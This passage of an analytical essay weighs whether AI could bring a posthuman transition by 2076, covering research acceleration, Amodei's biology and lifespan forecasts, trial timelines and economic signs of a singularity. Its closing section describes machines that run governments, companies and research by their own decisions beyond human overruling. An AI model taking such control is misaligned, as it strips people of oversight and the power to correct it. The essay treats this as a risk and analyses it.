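An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up sharply and then stop until someone improved the other process. Shortages of data or of computing for experiments could also end an acceleration, as could political opposition. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation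 of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Self-sustaining acceleration would make very capable machines by 2076 much more likely, but they could be built without it. Ten more years at the present pace would add about 150 points to the ECI, more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. This would require the supply of computing to keep growing for another decade, but steady progress could take almost five times as long and still reach the same level by 2076.

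Fast progress in AI research also might not spread to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress could accelerate on tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as programming and mathematics, while remaining slow on messier ones. A program can test thousands of algorithms overnight, whereas testing whether a drug makes people live longer takes years.

### A century of biology in ten years

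Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best-known case that AI could overcome this difficulty. His "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work by itself for weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that such machines would achieve in 5 to 10 years what would take human biologists 50 to 100.

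He rejects the idea that this would happen almost instantly. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and laws restrict trials on people. But he thinks more intelligence would help biology a great deal. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. A few people make many of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend on talent as well as on slow experiments. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

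Amodei therefore guesses that AI could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He doubts that it could manage a hundredfold, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time. Amodei is a former biologist who now runs an AI company, and he admits that his predictions don't come from any rigorous method. The speedup would also begin only once powerful AI exists. It probably did not exist by mid-2026, since Anthropic did not consider Opus 5 close to replacing its own researchers.

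Amodei's boldest medical forecast is a human lifespan of 150 years. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. But much of that gain came from reducing child deaths, which rich countries can't repeat. If record life expectancy kept rising at its past rate, another century would add only about 25 years, bringing Japanese women to about 112. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing. Amodei recognises this, and notes that some drugs have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent.

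A lifespan of 150 would also fall far short of Bostrom's threshold of 500. Amodei suggests that people who lived to 150 might survive until further treatments arrived, and so reach escape velocity, but he does not claim this is certain to be biologically possible. His forecasts for the mind come closer to a posthuman condition. He expects AI to help cure most mental illness, relieve everyday anxiety and anger, and make extraordinary experiences more common. If this worked for nearly everyone, it might meet Bostrom's criterion that psychological suffering be rare, though bereavement and war would still cause suffering.

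### Trials and patients

Clinical trials might delay a very effective treatment less than expected. Amodei argues that most trials are large and slow because most drugs barely work. In rich countries, about 140 of every thousand 90-year-olds die within a year. If a drug cut their risk seventyfold, as a life expectancy of 500 would require, only about two would die. A trial of a thousand 90-year-olds could show the difference in months.

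It would be much harder to show that a drug given at 40 prevents ageing, because only one or two in a thousand people of that age die each year even without the drug. Researchers would have to wait decades or find a reliable biological sign of ageing. Amodei considers such a sign perhaps the most important thing the field needs.

The more slowly a treatment would reach people, the sooner it would have to be discovered. Suppose that AI took ten years to find one, and that trials took a single year, as Amodei hopes. If the treatment then took 28 years to spread, as HIV drugs did, powerful AI would have to arrive by 2037. If it took two years, like the COVID-19 vaccines, 2063 would be early enough. A delay in adoption could therefore matter more than a ten-year error in forecasting when powerful AI will arrive.

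Forecasts for brain emulation depend heavily on the assumed speed-up. The slowest of the recording trends described earlier would reach every neuron in a human brain in 2204. If powerful AI arrived in 2037 and made progress ten times faster from then on, that date would move to about 2054. If it only doubled the pace, the date would be about 2120. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't happen within ten years of powerful AI, because of technical and social obstacles.

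### Signs in the economy

If AI were about to transform the world, its effects should start to appear in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what to look for. He argues that growth will accelerate if computers and software can replace most other goods and most human labour, because the fast-improving part of the economy will then take over the rest. Otherwise, the slow-improving parts will hold growth back.

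Nordhaus tested this mainly with American data. Signs of an approaching singularity would include faster productivity growth, a growing share of income going to owners of capital as machines replace workers, and computers and software making up a growing share of all capital. Most of the tests gave no sign of a singularity. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that he put any singularity about a century or more away.

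His data ended before the present AI boom, and the enormous spending on data centres should strengthen the second of those signs. But there is still little evidence of higher productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

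These tests are good at detecting a singularity that is already close, but they can't rule out one that begins in 2050. Hyperbolic growth looks ordinary for most of its course, so the economic signs might appear only a few years before the transformation.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI may be slow to appear. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the changes people and organisations make to use those products. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades too, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

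The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is convincing for hospitals but less so for AI companies, whose researchers adopted coding agents within months. AI could therefore speed up its own development long before it changed medicine. Slow adoption also wouldn't rule out a transition by 2076, since even adoption that took forty years would be complete by 2066.

The more important disagreement is about what AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. If they are right, AI could spread everywhere by 2076 and produce another boom on the scale of industrialisation, but that would not be a posthuman condition.

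### Where trends give way to causal claims

Exponential trends support only the first part of this case. The supply of computing has grown exponentially, and scores on the ECI have risen predictably with it. Anyone who expects more capable AI in 2028 is extrapolating from good data. The time-horizon trend also supports this expectation, though METR can no longer measure time horizons reliably for the best models.

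The prediction that acceleration would become self-sustaining is a claim about cause and effect. Trends supply some of the numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, but there is no long record from which to extrapolate the most important one, how much improvements in AI add to research. Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speed-up in biology is also a causal claim, which he infers from how past discoveries happened rather than by extending a trend.

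A person can therefore accept one part and doubt another. Good's argument, for example, does not depend on a trend. Someone could also expect AI to keep improving steadily for decades and still think that ageing will prove too complicated to stop.

### Superhuman machines and unenhanced people

If machines in 2076 were better than people at every kind of intellectual work, but human bodies and minds were much as they are today, the world would still not meet Bostrom's criteria for lifespan, control of experience or suffering.

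If the machines were persons, enough of them might help meet the criteria for population and intelligence. Five million copies of Amodei's powerful AI would make up less than 0.1 per cent of a combined population of humans and machines, which is not a "large fraction", however intelligent the copies were. Meeting the intelligence criterion would take billions of copies, and meeting the population criterion would take about a trillion. People might also reasonably doubt that identical copies of a program are separate persons.

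That leaves Bostrom's final criterion, a change as profound as any of the others. Whether it applies should depend on whether people or machines direct events. The world is still in a human condition if people decide what the machines do and can overrule them, because the machines are then extremely powerful tools. But if the machines run governments, companies and research by their own decisions, and people can no longer overrule them, they have become humanity's successors, which would count as a posthuman transition even if no human had been enhanced.

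Many cases would fall in between. A government might keep the legal right to reject a machine's advice but not understand the advice well enough to exercise that right. In 2026 AI development is still clearly under human direction, since people set the research priorities at AI companies and can stop the training of new models.

Machine successors could arrive sooner than modified humans because they would not require clinical trials or billions of patients to accept a treatment. But people have stronger reasons to prevent machine successors. Many would welcome a drug that kept them young, whereas governments and AI companies already treat losing control of AI as a danger.
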